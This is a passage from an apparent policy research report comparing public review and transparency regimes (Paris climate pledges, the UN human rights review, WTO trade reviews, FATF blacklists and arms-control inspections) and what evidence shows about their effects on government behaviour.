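| Clearly on track | Australia, Ethiopia, India, Indonesia, Iran, Morocco, Russia, Turkey, Vietnam |
| Possibly on track | China, European Union, Mexico, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, Thailand |
| Off track | Argentina, Brazil, Canada, Colombia, Japan, South Korea, United Arab Emirates, United Kingdom, United States |

Victor and colleagues surveyed climate officials, whose ratings of emitters' credibility have matched results well so far. The five emitters they rated most credible are all on track or possibly on track to meet their targets, and the two they rated least credible, the United States and Brazil, are off track.

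But being clearly on track does not mean that a country is making a great effort. Russia has promised to keep its emissions below 70 per cent of their 1990 level, and they have been below that since the 1990s. *G20 Countries Have Submitted Climate Progress Reports for the First Time* (Elliott, 2026) used the governments' own transparency reports and found that five of 14 G20 members were heading towards their 2030 targets. Four of the five already had emissions below their target level in 2022. Analysts cited by Dawn say that China also tends to set modest targets and exceed them.

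*Warming Projections Global Update* (Climate Action Tracker, 2026) projects warming of 2.7°C by 2100 under current policies and 2.6°C, only 0.1°C less, if every government meets its 2030 and 2035 targets. The second figure uses the policy projection for any country whose target is weaker than what its policies are expected to deliver, so meeting those targets doesn't lower the estimate.

The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) finds a slightly larger difference in its 2026 *Emissions Gap Report*, with warming of 2.8°C under current policies and 2.6°C if countries carry out all their pledges, according to Xinhua's *联合国环境署：全球减排有成效但力度仍不足* (2026). Small targets are a much bigger problem than missed ones. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports that meeting every pledge would cut emissions by 5 to 8 per cent between 2025 and 2030, but even a path that overshoots 1.5°C and returns to it by 2100 requires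 a cut of 18 per cent.

### Easy targets or weak governments?

Scholars debated why countries break treaties, and how to respond, long before the Paris Agreement. In *On Compliance* (1993), Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, both legal scholars, argued that governments keep most of their treaties most of the time and seldom set out to cheat. They attributed most failures to unclear rules, a lack of money, staff or technical skill, and the time policies take to work. If they are right, punishment does not address the cause of most failures, whereas a review can establish what went wrong, clarify the rule and arrange help.

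Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) replied in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* They accepted that compliance was high but pointed out that governments choose which treaties to sign, and often choose ones that require little more than they would have done anyway. They defined a treaty's "depth" as how far its requirements go beyond what governments would do without it. The deeper the treaty, the more a government gains by breaking it, and the stronger the enforcement has to be. A good record under shallow treaties therefore doesn't show whether review without punishment could sustain a deep one.

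In 2015 Turkey, which later hosted COP31, forecast that its emissions would reach 1,175 million tonnes in 2030 if it took no action, and it promised to stay 21 per cent below that, at 929 million. In 2023 it raised the promised cut to 41 per cent, which lowered the 2030 target to about 695 million tonnes. This met the Paris Agreement's requirement that each pledge go further than the last. But the new target is still higher than Turkey's emissions in 2022, which were about 558 million tonnes, not counting the carbon its forests absorb. Its emissions can grow by nearly 3 per cent every year until 2030 without breaking the pledge.

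Downs and colleagues would expect Turkey to comply but would not attribute its compliance to the pledge, because the 41 per cent emissions cut is measured against the government's own forecast.

The Chayeses' account fits a different part of the Turkish case. Elliott notes that two sets of tables in Turkey's first transparency report gave different emissions for 2022. The expert reviewers raised the discrepancy, and Turkey confirmed which figure was right. This is the kind of repair the Chayeses had in mind, and it helps anyone tracking Turkey's emissions.

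The Kyoto Protocol provides a better example of review building capacity. In 2008, after reviewers had raised the problem, its compliance committee found that Greece no longer had a working system for compiling its emissions inventory. The committee suspended Greece from emissions trading until it fixed the system, which gave Greece a motive beyond embarrassment. Greece fixed it within months.

Weak capacity does little to explain why some large emitters are off track for 2030. Canada, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom have some of the world's most capable administrations, and their targets are clear numbers. The Chayeses' point about delay explains these cases better, since power stations and heating systems take decades to replace. The simplest explanation is that these governments promised something difficult. Britain is off track despite roughly halving its emissions since 1990,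 while Turkey has more than doubled its emissions and is clearly on track. Compliance is therefore a poor measure of effort, though the comparison doesn't show which government behaved better, because Turkey is poorer and has more reason to let its emissions grow.

The record of the large emitters mostly supports Downs and colleagues. Their remedy is less convincing, because Kyoto had deeper commitments for some countries and a formal penalty, and Canada avoided both by withdrawing.

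### Looking for an effect

One way to estimate how targets affected emissions is to compare countries that had binding targets under the Kyoto Protocol with countries that did not. This comparison could overstate the effect, because the countries that accepted targets may have been planning to cut emissions anyway.

Aichele and Felbermayr (2012), in *Kyoto and the Carbon Footprint of Nations*, tried to separate the effect of Kyoto targets from other differences between countries, using data on 40 countries from 1995 to 2007. They used membership of the International Criminal Court to predict which countries would take on targets, reasoning that membership reflects a general willingness to join treaties but does not itself affect emissions. They estimated that Kyoto commitments reduced domestic emissions by about 7 per cent. Emissions from consumption in those countries did not fall, because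 imports of carbon-intensive goods rose, which suggests that the targets moved emissions abroad rather than reducing them.

Two later studies used synthetic controls. In this method, researchers find a weighted mix of countries without targets that matched the emissions of a country with one in earlier years, then compare the two after the target takes effect. In *The Kyoto Protocol*, Maamoun (2019) used a version of this method and also found a reduction of about 7 per cent for the ratifying industrialised countries as a group. In *Analyzing the Effectiveness of International Environmental Policies*, Almer and Winkler (2017) examined the major emitters with targets one at a time and found very little evidence of any reduction. Even for binding targets, the best estimates range from almost no effect to a modest one, partly offset by emissions that moved abroad.

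The Paris Agreement is harder to study because almost every country joined, so researchers have no comparison group and mostly compare the years before and after. *The G20 Emission Projections to 2030 Improved since the Paris Agreement, but Only Slightly* (Nascimento, Kuramochi and Höhne, 2022) compares projections made in 2015 and 2021 with the same method. Projected G20 emissions for 2030 fell by almost 15 per cent between the two. The pandemic accounted for about a quarter of the change, and new policies, better technology and slower economic growth accounted for most of the rest. In Climate Action Tracker's *CAT global update*, Höhne also credited the agreement with lowering projected warming from 3.6°C to 2.6°C.

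Such figures also reflect changes other than the agreement, such as the collapse in the price of solar panels. According to Xinhua, the UNEP report found that solar capacity grew seven times as much between 2013 and 2025 as forecasters had expected in 2015. Cheap solar power would have lowered the projections even without a treaty. The agreement may have helped to make solar power cheap by persuading investors that demand would last, but a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the agreement's effect from that of falling prices.

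There is much better evidence that climate policies work once governments adopt them. EconoTimes' *UNEP Finds Electricity Policies Cut Emissions 9% as Pledges Lag* (2026) reports on a UNEP review of more than 220 evaluations, in which electricity policies cut that sector's emissions by an average of 9 per cent compared with a baseline without them. Of 69 large falls in emissions between 2000 and 2020, 63 came within two years of a new or stronger policy. This second figure should be read with care because it leaves out policies that were not followed by a large fall. Stechemesser and colleagues (2024), who report the same 63 in *Climate Policies That Achieved Major Emission Reductions*, searched about 1,500 policies to find them.

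None of this shows that pledges cause policies. The transparency reports could help, since governments are asked to estimate in them what each policy has achieved. Elliott found that no G20 member had done so for all its policies, and that Argentina, Russia and Saudi Arabia had listed no policies.

The clearest evidence on the effects of reporting comes from companies. In 2013 the British government began requiring listed companies to disclose their greenhouse gas emissions in their annual reports. *The Impact of Carbon Disclosure Mandates on Emissions and Financial Operating Performance* (Downar et al., 2021) compared these companies' industrial plants with similar European plants whose owners did not have to do this. The British companies' emissions fell by about 8 per cent relative to the others. Plants in both groups already had to report to the EU's emissions trading system, so the difference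 seems to come from publishing the total where investors and journalists would see it. The test would be hard to repeat for governments, because nearly all of them had to start filing Paris reports at the same time. The result may also not apply to governments, because they don't have shareholders who can sell their shares.

### Published targets in court

Courts, unlike the Paris reviewers, can order a government to act. In *Urgenda v Netherlands*, the Dutch Supreme Court ruled in December 2019 that the state had to cut emissions to at least 25 per cent below 1990 levels by the end of 2020. The judges relied on human rights law and on the IPCC's range of 25 to 40 per cent. The government's own published targets also counted against it, because it had aimed for a 30 per cent cut until 2011, then adopted a weaker target, and could not give the court a scientific reason why a smaller cut was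 enough. It closed one coal plant early and restricted others, and emissions in 2020 were about 25 per cent below 1990 levels, partly because of the pandemic and a mild winter.

France exceeded its official carbon budget for 2015 to 2018, and campaigners used the missed target in court. In October 2021, a Paris court gave the state until the end of 2022 to make up the 15 million tonnes still outstanding. Similarly, in the 2024 case *KlimaSeniorinnen*, brought by an association of older women, the European Court of Human Rights counted Switzerland's failure to meet its 2020 target among its reasons for finding a violation.

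British campaigners won in court by challenging the quality of the government's climate plan. In 2022 the High Court in London found that a minister had approved the net zero strategy without being told that the policies officials could quantify would deliver only 95 per cent of the cuts required for the mid-2030s. The court ordered a new plan, and in 2024 ruled that the replacement was also unlawful. Both rulings required the government to show how its policies would achieve the required cuts, but neither ordered it to reduce emissions.

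A government that loses in court can change the target. In November 2023, a German court ruled that the government had to adopt emergency programmes for transport and buildings, because emissions from both sectors had exceeded their annual limits. The following year, parliament amended the climate law so that the government no longer had to adopt such a programme when a single sector exceeded its limit. After a ruling against Switzerland, both chambers of the Swiss parliament declared that the country was already doing enough.

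All these cases depended on independent courts and on rights or targets that national judges could apply, which fits Keohane and Oppenheimer's idea of treaties as "hooks". Similar claims would be hopeless in many of the countries with the weakest targets. An advisory opinion that the International Court of Justice gave in July 2025 may be more useful to campaigners. The court held that governments have limited discretion over what goes into an NDC and must use due diligence to make it reflect their highest possible ambition. The opinion is not binding, but it gives national judges a basis for assessing whether a target is adequate, which the Paris reviewers are not allowed to do.

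### When a government rejects the agreement

The United States has left the Paris Agreement twice. Donald Trump announced the first withdrawal in June 2017. It took effect in November 2020, and Joe Biden brought the country back in February 2021. Trump ordered the second withdrawal on his first day back in office in January 2025, and it took effect a year later.

Public criticism had a good chance of holding a reluctant government to its word in 2017, when the United States announced that it would leave the Paris Agreement. The leaders of France, Germany and Italy objected within hours, as did many American companies and mayors, and several states formed an alliance to pursue the American target themselves. The government went ahead anyway. It did not want the foreign critics' approval, and it presented its defiance to voters as an achievement. An election later led the country to rejoin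 the agreement, and another led it to withdraw again.

Leaving the agreement also ends the review. The American transparency report that Elliott analysed dates from the last weeks of the Biden administration, and the agreement no longer requires the United States to submit such reports. In April 2025 the government also failed to submit its annual emissions inventory under the 1992 convention. The Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, obtained the document through a freedom of information request and published it. Outsiders could fill the gap because officials had already compiled the figures. If the government stops collecting the data, outsiders may not be able to fill the gap for long.

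The United States changed its policies as well as its pledge. NewClimate Institute raised the lower end of its 2030 emissions projection for the 25 emitters by about 1.5 billion tonnes in a single year, mostly because of American rollbacks. Climate Action Tracker estimates that removing the American targets after the withdrawal adds only 0.06 to 0.07°C to projected warming.

No other country followed the United States out of the Paris Agreement the first time, though some people had feared that others would. Some had hoped that other countries would make up for its absence. China, Japan and South Korea announced net zero targets in September and October 2020, weeks before the American exit and before anyone knew who would win the US election. The European Union raised its 2030 target for cutting emissions from 40 to 55 per cent that December. In the same month, however, Brazil kept its percentage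 target but revised its 2005 baseline upwards, which let it emit more.

No other country has left since the second withdrawal either, but there are fewer signs of extra effort this time. Before the withdrawal took effect, UNEP had found that no G20 member had strengthened its 2030 target, according to Japan Beyond Coal's *UN “Emissions Gap Report 2025”*. In September 2025, China promised to cut emissions by 7 to 10 per cent from their peak by 2035. Climate Action Tracker judges that the 2035 pledges as a whole did not meaningfully improve the outlook, and says that Canada, New Zealand and the United States are rolling back their policies.

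In October 2025 the UN expected the pledges to cut global emissions by 10 per cent between 2019 and 2035, as Aris (2026) reported in *UN forecasts 10% drop in emissions by 2035*. A year later its estimate had fallen to 6 per cent, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *World's climate pledges would cut emissions a tenth of what's needed*, which links the fall to the American exit. Removing a very large emitter's pledge lowers the total even if every other pledge stays the same, so the drop is not evidence that other governments became less committed.

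On the whole, other governments seem to have carried on much as they would have if the United States had stayed, although nobody can observe what they would have pledged in that case. This fits Bodansky's doubt that many of them adjust their efforts to one another's. It also helps to explain why the agreement survived, because if countries hardly respond to one another's good behaviour, bad behaviour by one is also fairly unlikely to spread to the rest.

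## Public reviews in human rights, trade and money-laundering control

Governments have reviewed one another in other fields for longer than under the Paris Agreement, and some of those reviews are easier to test. Three of them have different consequences for a government that does badly. In the UN's human rights review, a government has to listen to criticism from other governments. In the trade review, governments cannot use the findings as a basis for enforcement. In money-laundering control, a government can end up on a public list that banks around the world consult.

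### How the human rights review works

The Universal Periodic Review (UPR) began in 2008 and covers all 193 UN members. The UN Human Rights Council, a body of 47 elected governments, examines each country about every five years. The review is based on the government's own report, findings by other UN bodies, and submissions from campaign groups and other outsiders. Delegates then meet in Geneva for three and a half hours, and anyone can watch online. Any UN member may criticise the government and recommend changes, and the government must say which recommendations it accepts. The first two rounds produced 57,966 recommendations, about 150 per review, according to *International Monitoring and Domestic Accountability* (Schmidt, 2025), a working paper by a political scientist at Cornell University.

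Governments in the UPR may call a policy inadequate, unlike the Paris expert reviewers. But the UPR has no formal system for checking between reviews whether a country has carried out the recommendations it accepted, as Carraro and Jongen (2020) point out in *Peer Review in Financial Integrity Matters*, a comparison of peer review systems for a UN panel.

Governments accept most recommendations, partly because many are easy to accept. In the first 20 sessions, they accepted 96 per cent of those that contained praise or required very little, such as sharing good practice. They accepted 84 per cent of general calls for action and 56 per cent of requests to change their behaviour.

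In 2014 UPR Info, a campaign group in Geneva, found that about halfway to their next review, governments had fully or partly carried out 48 per cent of the recommendations they had accepted and 19 per cent of the rest. The gap could mean that a public promise helps, but governments also have good reason to accept recommendations they already planned to carry out. The figures therefore measure compliance but are weak evidence of whether the promises caused it.

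### Friends and rivals

When Tunisia came up for review in 2008, more than 50 of the 64 countries that spoke congratulated it. Japan, which gave it aid, called it a model of democracy. Less than three years later, a popular uprising drove out its president.

Tunisia's review was an extreme case of a general pattern. Across some 41,000 recommendations, governments asked less of countries that voted as they did in the UN General Assembly, and donors were gentler with the countries that received much of their aid. Terman and Byun (2021), in *Punishment and Politicization in the International Human Rights Regime*, found that governments criticise their adversaries on issues that threaten a regime's power and legitimacy, and raise safer issues with their friends. An overwhelming majority of the people Carraro surveyed or interviewed about the UPR thought that power imbalances made the review too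 lenient on some countries. Many also said that governments negotiated for more flattering wording in the final report.

Governments are more likely to accept criticism when it comes from a friend. Among recommendations of similar content and severity, a government was 6 percentage points more likely to accept one for each standard deviation by which the sender's voting record was closer to its own. For the most demanding recommendations, the difference was 8 points. A government can dismiss a rival's complaint as hostility, but a friend who complains is risking a useful relationship, which is the kind of costly signal that is convincing in Kydd's theory. Political ties therefore make the review more lenient on average, but they also make some of its criticism more persuasive. Accepting a recommendation is only a statement, however, and the data do not show whether governments carried out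 their friends' recommendations more often.

### What changes in a review year

In most research on shaming, the effect of criticism is hard to isolate because critics target governments that abuse people. A bad record after the criticism may simply continue the one that provoked it. The UPR helps researchers avoid this problem because the Council drew lots in 2007 to decide the order of the reviews. Schmidt used the draw to compare countries under review with other countries in each year from 2008 to 2020.

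| Share of countries that, in a given year | Not under review | Under review |
|---|---|---|
| Gave an amnesty to political opponents | 2.4% | 4.4% |
| Began prosecuting officials for abuses, after a year without such trials | 13.5% | 18.2% |
| Set up a truth commission | 1.6% | 0.2% |

Governments under review also granted fewer amnesties to their own officials for past abuses. But torture, political killings and general respect for human rights did not change, and there was no sign that reviews made abuse worse.

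Schmidt's explanation is that governments react to what reviewers are looking at. A president can free a prisoner in a day and announce it in Geneva, but getting thousands of police officers to stop beating suspects takes years, and the president may not want to do it. A truth commission, which investigates past abuses, might give future critics new evidence. Reviewers also rarely ask for one. In the first two rounds, six comments mentioned a truth commission, while 503 mentioned impunity.

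The percentages make these effects look bigger than they are. Only about 470 reviews fall in the period, so the figures imply roughly ten extra amnesties for opponents and six fewer truth commissions worldwide over 13 years. The extra amnesties still matter a great deal to the prisoners. The drop in truth commissions is less certain, because it depends on only one commission having been set up in a review year, when about seven would have been normal.

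The draw was also incomplete, because the Council set the review years of 56 countries by when their terms as members ended. When the tests keep those countries' dates fixed, the result for opposition amnesties holds, but the results for trials and truth commissions become less secure. More fundamentally, every country gets reviewed, so the study can only compare review years with other years. This method would miss any slow improvement in behaviour that the existence of the UPR had caused everywhere.

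The effects appeared only in the year of the review. Schmidt considers the evidence indecisive on whether governments were managing their image or making real reforms. His clearest example is also ambiguous. At its review in October 2013, Israel announced that it would release a group of Palestinian prisoners that night, and several of its critics welcomed the news. But Israel had already agreed to release prisoners as a confidence-building measure with the Palestinians, so the review may have affected the timing of the announcement more than the release.

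Amnesties for opponents increased most where courts place few limits on the leader. But the climate officials in the previous surveys expected naming and shaming to work best in countries with strong democratic institutions. Both patterns could hold for different kinds of change. A leader whom no court can stop is free to make a quick gesture such as an amnesty, while a lasting change in policy probably needs courts, parliaments and campaigners to defend it.

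### Two older answers

Emilie Hafner-Burton's *Sticks and Stones* (2008) is the best-known evidence that shaming can fail. It examined public criticism by the UN, campaigners and the news media across 145 countries from 1975 to 2000. After criticism, governments often improved political rights but seldom reduced killings or torture, which sometimes increased. Hafner-Burton suggests that some leaders could not control their security forces. Others seem to have undermined their own concessions, for example by allowing an election and then terrorising the opposition's supporters.

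This study cannot fully correct for critics choosing the worst offenders, and Schmidt's lottery produced no sign of the increase in abuse. But in both studies, governments changed what leaders could change by their own decisions, while violence hardly changed.

Parties to the UN Convention against Torture must report regularly to a committee of independent experts, which questions them and publishes its conclusions. In *Do Self-Reporting Regimes Matter?* (2019), Cosette Creamer and Beth Simmons found that this reporting was associated with less torture. They attribute the association to domestic politics, saying the reports gave campaigners an occasion to submit their own evidence, journalists something to cover and legislators a reason to debate the law.

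Governments were not randomly assigned to report, however, and many report late or not at all, so a government that files a thorough report may already be trying to reduce torture. The two findings could also both be true, because Schmidt looked for changes within a few years of a single session, whereas pressure from campaigners may take several reports to build. There is also some evidence that the UPR reaches the public in the country under review. Google searches about human rights rise there, and Burmese newspapers covered their country's 2011 review candidly despite heavy censorship.

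### The empty seat

The United States announced in August 2025 that it would boycott its fourth review, and its delegation did not appear on 7 November, according to Northeastern Law's *United States Opts Out of Universal Periodic Review* (2025). It had not submitted a national report either. The Council urged it to cooperate and moved the review to November 2026, which carried no direct consequences, according to Bernama's *US Refuses To Take Part In UN Review Of Its Human Rights*. The delegation was absent again on 10 November 2026. The Council then postponed the review until January 2027, as reported in Xinhua's *U.S. skips UN human rights review for second time* (2026).

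Under the Council's practice, a review cannot go ahead without the country concerned, according to ABC News' *The US to become first nation to fully shun a UN* (2026). A government can therefore avoid its review by not attending. Avoiding the Paris reviews is harder because it requires leaving the treaty.

Israel had skipped its session in January 2013 but attended a new one that October after months of diplomatic pressure. Pressure has not worked on the United States so far. Its State Department told the Associated Press that "we give no credibility to the agency" and accused the Council of failing to condemn the worst violators. Evidence that governments go easier on their friends gives that complaint some support, though the United States also benefits from such leniency.

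ISHR's *US skipping mandatory review requires immediate response from UN Human Rights Council* (2026), a statement by a Geneva campaign group, calls for closer scrutiny of the United States. Other campaigners want the UN's human rights chief to present an update on the country early in 2027. Either step would continue the criticism without American consent, but the government would not have to answer it, as it does in a review. Lane (2026) argues that such absences and withdrawals have broken the UPR's claim to universality several times. The body that the UPR replaced had examined countries selectively. Universal attendance was the UPR's main improvement on that body, and it now depends on governments continuing to care about being absent.

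### Trade reviews

A country that loses a case at the World Trade Organization (WTO) can face trade retaliation, but the WTO's Trade Policy Review is separate from its disputes. Under the WTO's founding agreement, the review is not "intended to serve as a basis for the enforcement of specific obligations". Dispute panels have respected this. In a 1999 ruling on Canadian aircraft subsidies, the panel gave no weight to Canada's trade policy review, which Brazil had cited.

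The timetable depends on a country's share of world trade. The four largest traders, counting the European Union as one, face a review every three years, the next 16 every five years and most others every seven. The government writes a policy statement, and WTO staff research and write a separate, longer report. Other members send questions in advance and discuss both documents with the government over two days. Nobody votes on whether the country has kept its obligations. The WTO publishes the reports and the minutes.

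The ban on enforcement should make governments more candid, since an official's admission of a subsidy cannot be used as evidence before a panel. But the protection is limited, because a rival that first learns of the subsidy in the review can collect its own evidence and use it to bring a case.

The trade review is better researched than the UPR in one sense, because independent staff examine the policies before the diplomats speak. But Carraro and Jongen found that its advice tends to be generic, and it is hard to check whether a government has followed generic advice. They also report that officials find specific, step-by-step recommendations the most useful.

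There seems to be no study of the review's effect on trade policy as strong as Schmidt's on human rights. Researchers could check whether governments remove trade barriers shortly before or after a review, because the WTO sets the dates well ahead and not in response to a country's behaviour. For now, the evidence is circumstantial. Supporters say the review helps governments internally by making ministries collect all their trade measures in one place. Valentin Zahrnt argued in *The WTO's Trade Policy Review Mechanism* (2009) that the reviews should do more to reach the public debate at home, where governments gain or lose the will to open their markets.

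Despite decades of reviews, some WTO members still fail even to report their subsidies on time. More transparency could not have done much about the American tariff increases of 2025 either, because the government announced them publicly. Reviews can help when governments do not know what others are doing, but they are less useful when governments already know and object.

### Ratings and blacklists

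The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries set up in 1989, writes the international standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. Together with nine regional bodies, it monitors more than 200 countries and territories. Some researchers want to copy its methods for AI.

The FATF's reviews, called mutual evaluations, start with information from the government. Trained experts, mostly officials from other countries, then visit and rate both the country's laws, such as whether banks must identify their customers, and the results, such as whether prosecutors convict money launderers. FATF members discuss the experts' report, and the country under review cannot block it alone. The FATF then publishes the report with the ratings.

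A country with serious failings normally gets a year to improve. If it does not improve enough, the FATF can put it on the grey list, for countries under increased monitoring, and agree a plan with deadlines. The FATF calls on other governments to protect their financial systems against the few countries on its blacklist. Unlike the Paris committee, which is reluctant to name countries, the FATF names them in both lists, which it updates three times a year. In February 2020 there were 18 countries on the grey list and two on the blacklist.

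Julia Morse, a political scientist, argues in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019) that banks penalize countries on the FATF's grey list. The FATF itself cannot fine a country, and it does not tell banks to stop doing business in grey-listed countries. But a bank in London cannot easily judge how well a distant country supervises its financial system, so it relies on the FATF's judgment. When a country is listed, the bank does more checks, charges more or takes its money elsewhere. Local banks and businesses then press their government to do what the FATF wants.

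Morse found that international banks moved resources away from listed countries, and that listing significantly increased the number of countries with laws against terrorist financing. This is the best quantitative evidence for the system, but the FATF lists countries with weak laws, which have the most room to improve and may face pressure from the United States or the European Union at the same time. Morse compared them with countries that were not listed, though no such comparison can remove every difference between the two groups. New laws are also much easier to count than any terrorist financing they prevent.

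Other studies disagree about how much listing affects financial flows. Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold of the International Monetary Fund, in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021), estimated that capital inflows fall by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP when a country goes on the grey list. That estimate is surprisingly large, and some listed countries had other problems that could have deterred investors. Robert Kudrle, in *Did Blacklisting Hurt the Tax Havens?* (2009), found no consistent effect of earlier blacklists on banking in tax havens.

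Markets were responding partly to regulators. In 2012 HSBC agreed to pay American authorities $1.9 billion after letting Mexican drug cartels launder money through its accounts. European law requires extra checks on dealings with high-risk countries, and the EU's list of them largely follows the FATF's. Banks have good reason to avoid a listed country when their own regulators may punish them for a mistake there.

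### Good laws and poor results

The FATF calculated in 2022 that 76 per cent of countries had satisfactory laws and regulations, up from 36 per cent in 2012. Carraro and Jongen found in 2020 that most countries had good ratings for their laws, but a large share rated only moderate or low for effectiveness. They report wide agreement that blacklists lead countries to change their laws quickly, but some researchers doubt that the lists encourage governments to go any further. Ronald Pol estimated in *Anti-money laundering* (2020) that anti-money-laundering controls as a whole intercept less than 0.1 per cent of criminal money. This estimate is rough because nobody knows how much criminal money there is.

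The blacklists may have changed practice in some places. For *Global Shell Games* (2014), Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as consultants and sent more than 7,000 emails to firms that set up companies, asking for a company whose owner would be hard to trace. Nearly half of the firms that replied did not ask for proper identification. Firms in tax havens followed the rules more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States. Tax havens had been the main targets of the early blacklists, so this result is consistent with blacklisting having worked. However, the experiment did not test the effect of the lists, and the havens had also faced other kinds of pressure.

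Some countries, such as the United States, escape this pressure. In its 2016 evaluation, the United States got the lowest possible rating for transparency about who owns companies. Its other ratings were good enough to keep it off the list, but a listing would have been hard to imagine anyway, because few international banks can do without dollars. Congress passed a law in 2021 that required companies to report their owners to the government, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies.

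Poorer countries are in the opposite position, because a bank may earn so little there that it leaves rather than pay for extra checks. Families may then find it harder to receive money from relatives abroad. A small administration may also have to assign scarce staff to laws designed for large financial centres. The FATF has accepted part of this criticism. In October 2024 it changed its criteria so that it will normally leave the least developed countries off the list unless they pose a significant risk.

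Governments can also use the standards as a pretext for restricting critics. In December 2020 Turkey passed a law that allowed the interior ministry to suspend association staff who faced terrorism charges, and said the law met FATF requirements. Human rights groups objected that Turkish prosecutors bring such charges against peaceful critics. The law hurt campaigners, and the FATF still put Turkey on its grey list in October 2021.

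### Does openness need leverage?

| | Who can make a bad review costly | Best evidence of change | What has not clearly changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rights | Friendly governments, campaigners at home | More opposition amnesties and trials of officials in review years | Torture and killings |
| Trade | Nobody, through the review itself | Mostly claims by supporters | Trade barriers |
| Money laundering | Banks and their regulators | More laws against terrorist financing after listing | The amount of criminal money |

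The table suggests that openness alone has a small effect, and that a review achieves more when someone with leverage uses it. The comparison is imperfect because the FATF's experts ask for specific laws, which a parliament can pass in a few months, while the UPR's diplomats often ask for changes in how thousands of police officers behave. Even without the banks, the FATF would probably get more of what it asked for than the UPR would.

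Reviews of foreign bribery help separate the two explanations. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has a working group in which government experts review one another's enforcement of a 1997 treaty against bribing foreign officials. Like the FATF, it has clear standards, gives specific advice, and publishes reports that the country under review cannot veto. But it has no list that makes banks withdraw from a country. All 44 members have made foreign bribery a crime, as Carraro and Jongen report, so governments can pass such laws without a threat from banks. However, countries had to pass such a law to join the treaty, and governments unwilling to do so could stay out.

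Enforcement was much weaker. Transparency International, a campaign group, judged in 2018 that only seven of the 44 actively enforced the treaty. Research in Vietnam found that firms from member countries became less likely to pay bribes after the working group began a tougher round of reviews in 2010, but only if their home country enforced the treaty at least to some extent. Firms from countries outside the treaty seem to have paid more. An expert review can apparently change what companies do without help from banks, if a prosecutor at home might act on it.

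Leverage therefore has to belong to someone with a reason to use it, but it doesn't have to come from abroad or from markets. A government that criticises an ally's human rights record risks damaging the relationship to help people in another country, so it usually keeps quiet. A bank that avoids a listed country protects itself from fines, and the pressure on that country is a side effect. The penalty therefore costs little to impose, unlike most sanctions. But the pressure falls where banks lose least by withdrawing, which may not be where most of the dirty money is.

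## Published declarations in arms control

Military declarations can help a rival attack the government that publishes them, a risk that greenhouse gas emissions figures do not carry even when they are embarrassing. A map of missile bases would show the rival where to strike, details of how a weapon works could help it copy the weapon, and an honest count of a small arsenal could show it that an attack would succeed. But the rival has good reason to ask for such information, because it cannot safely limit its own weapons without knowing what the other side is building.

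Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that the trade-off between transparency and security is the main obstacle to limiting weapons. The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016, and rivals could often reach the same balance of power more cheaply by agreeing that both would build less. The usual explanation for why they don't is that each fears the other will cheat in secret, but Coe and Vaynman reply that a government could remove this fear by letting the other side inspect whatever it liked. If inspectors caught any cheating at once, the other side could respond in time without having to trust anyone. Coe and Vaynman therefore ask why governments rarely offer such inspections.

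### Too little monitoring, or too much

In one model, a country may secretly arm and a rival tries to prevent this with a deal. Suppose that a secret weapons programme costs 1 and has a 20 per cent chance of succeeding before the rival can react. Success would be worth 30 more to the country than having no deal, so cheating is worth 5 on average after subtracting the cost. The rival can offer a reward for compliance worth at most 10 without ending up worse off itself. The country loses that reward if its cheating is discovered, so it keeps the deal only if the chance of discovery is at least 50 per cent. The rival would always notice a finished weapon, which accounts for 20 percentage points. The other 30 must come from the 80 per cent of cases in which the programme has not yet succeeded, so the rival has to detect at least 37.5 per cent of those.

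If the rival's satellites and spies can detect at least 37.5 per cent of programmes on their own, the two countries can make a deal without inspections. If they can detect only 20 per cent, the country has to let inspectors in, and the inspectors may also learn where its defences are weak. If the rival would rather attack than keep the deal once inspections are good enough to detect 30 per cent of programmes, no level of inspection works. If it would attack only above 60 per cent, any detection rate between 37.5 and 60 per cent works.

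The trade-off is worse when a weapon is small, resembles civilian technology or sits next to other secrets. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) examines how technology with both civilian and military uses affects arms control. Inspectors have to look more closely at such technology to tell the two uses apart, and closer inspection can expose more secrets.

Coe and Vaynman test the theory on three periods. In the 1920s and 1930s, the great powers limited large warships without inspections, because a battleship took years to build in a dockyard that spies and journalists could watch. They could not agree to limit armies or aircraft. A factory that made airliners could switch to bombers, so France insisted on inspections, and Britain refused. The British Admiralty warned in 1932 that some stocks of war material had fallen to a "dangerously low level", which was acceptable only as long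 as other countries did not know. If France found out, it might stop believing Britain's promise to help defend it against Germany.

Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but continued to obstruct UN inspectors. The inspectors wanted to enter palaces where Saddam Hussein lived and to question the office that had hidden the programmes and also managed his personal security. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that he was hiding weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

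In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections to enforce a ban on intermediate-range missiles. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realised that they could not accept their own proposal either, because Soviet inspectors would see too much. In the second round of talks, American officials devised a sensor for the gate of a missile factory that showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. The two countries signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 1987.

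Cabinet papers and recordings of Saddam's meetings are good evidence that leaders worried about what inspectors would see, but showing that this worry decided the outcome is harder. Coe and Vaynman believe that without the trade-off, Iraq would have opened up completely and so averted the war, but the United States also wanted Saddam gone, and proof that he had disarmed might not have been enough. The missile talks also restarted in 1985, the year Mikhail Gorbachev came to power. According to New Books Network's summary, Vaynman's later book *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) argues that uncertainty caused by political changes such as a new leader can itself make arms control possible.

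### Biological weapons: reports that nobody checks

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans the development, production and possession of biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. In 1986 its members agreed to exchange information every year to reduce "ambiguities, doubts and suspicions". Governments now declare laboratories, biological defence programmes, disease outbreaks, relevant laws, vaccine factories and any past weapons programmes.

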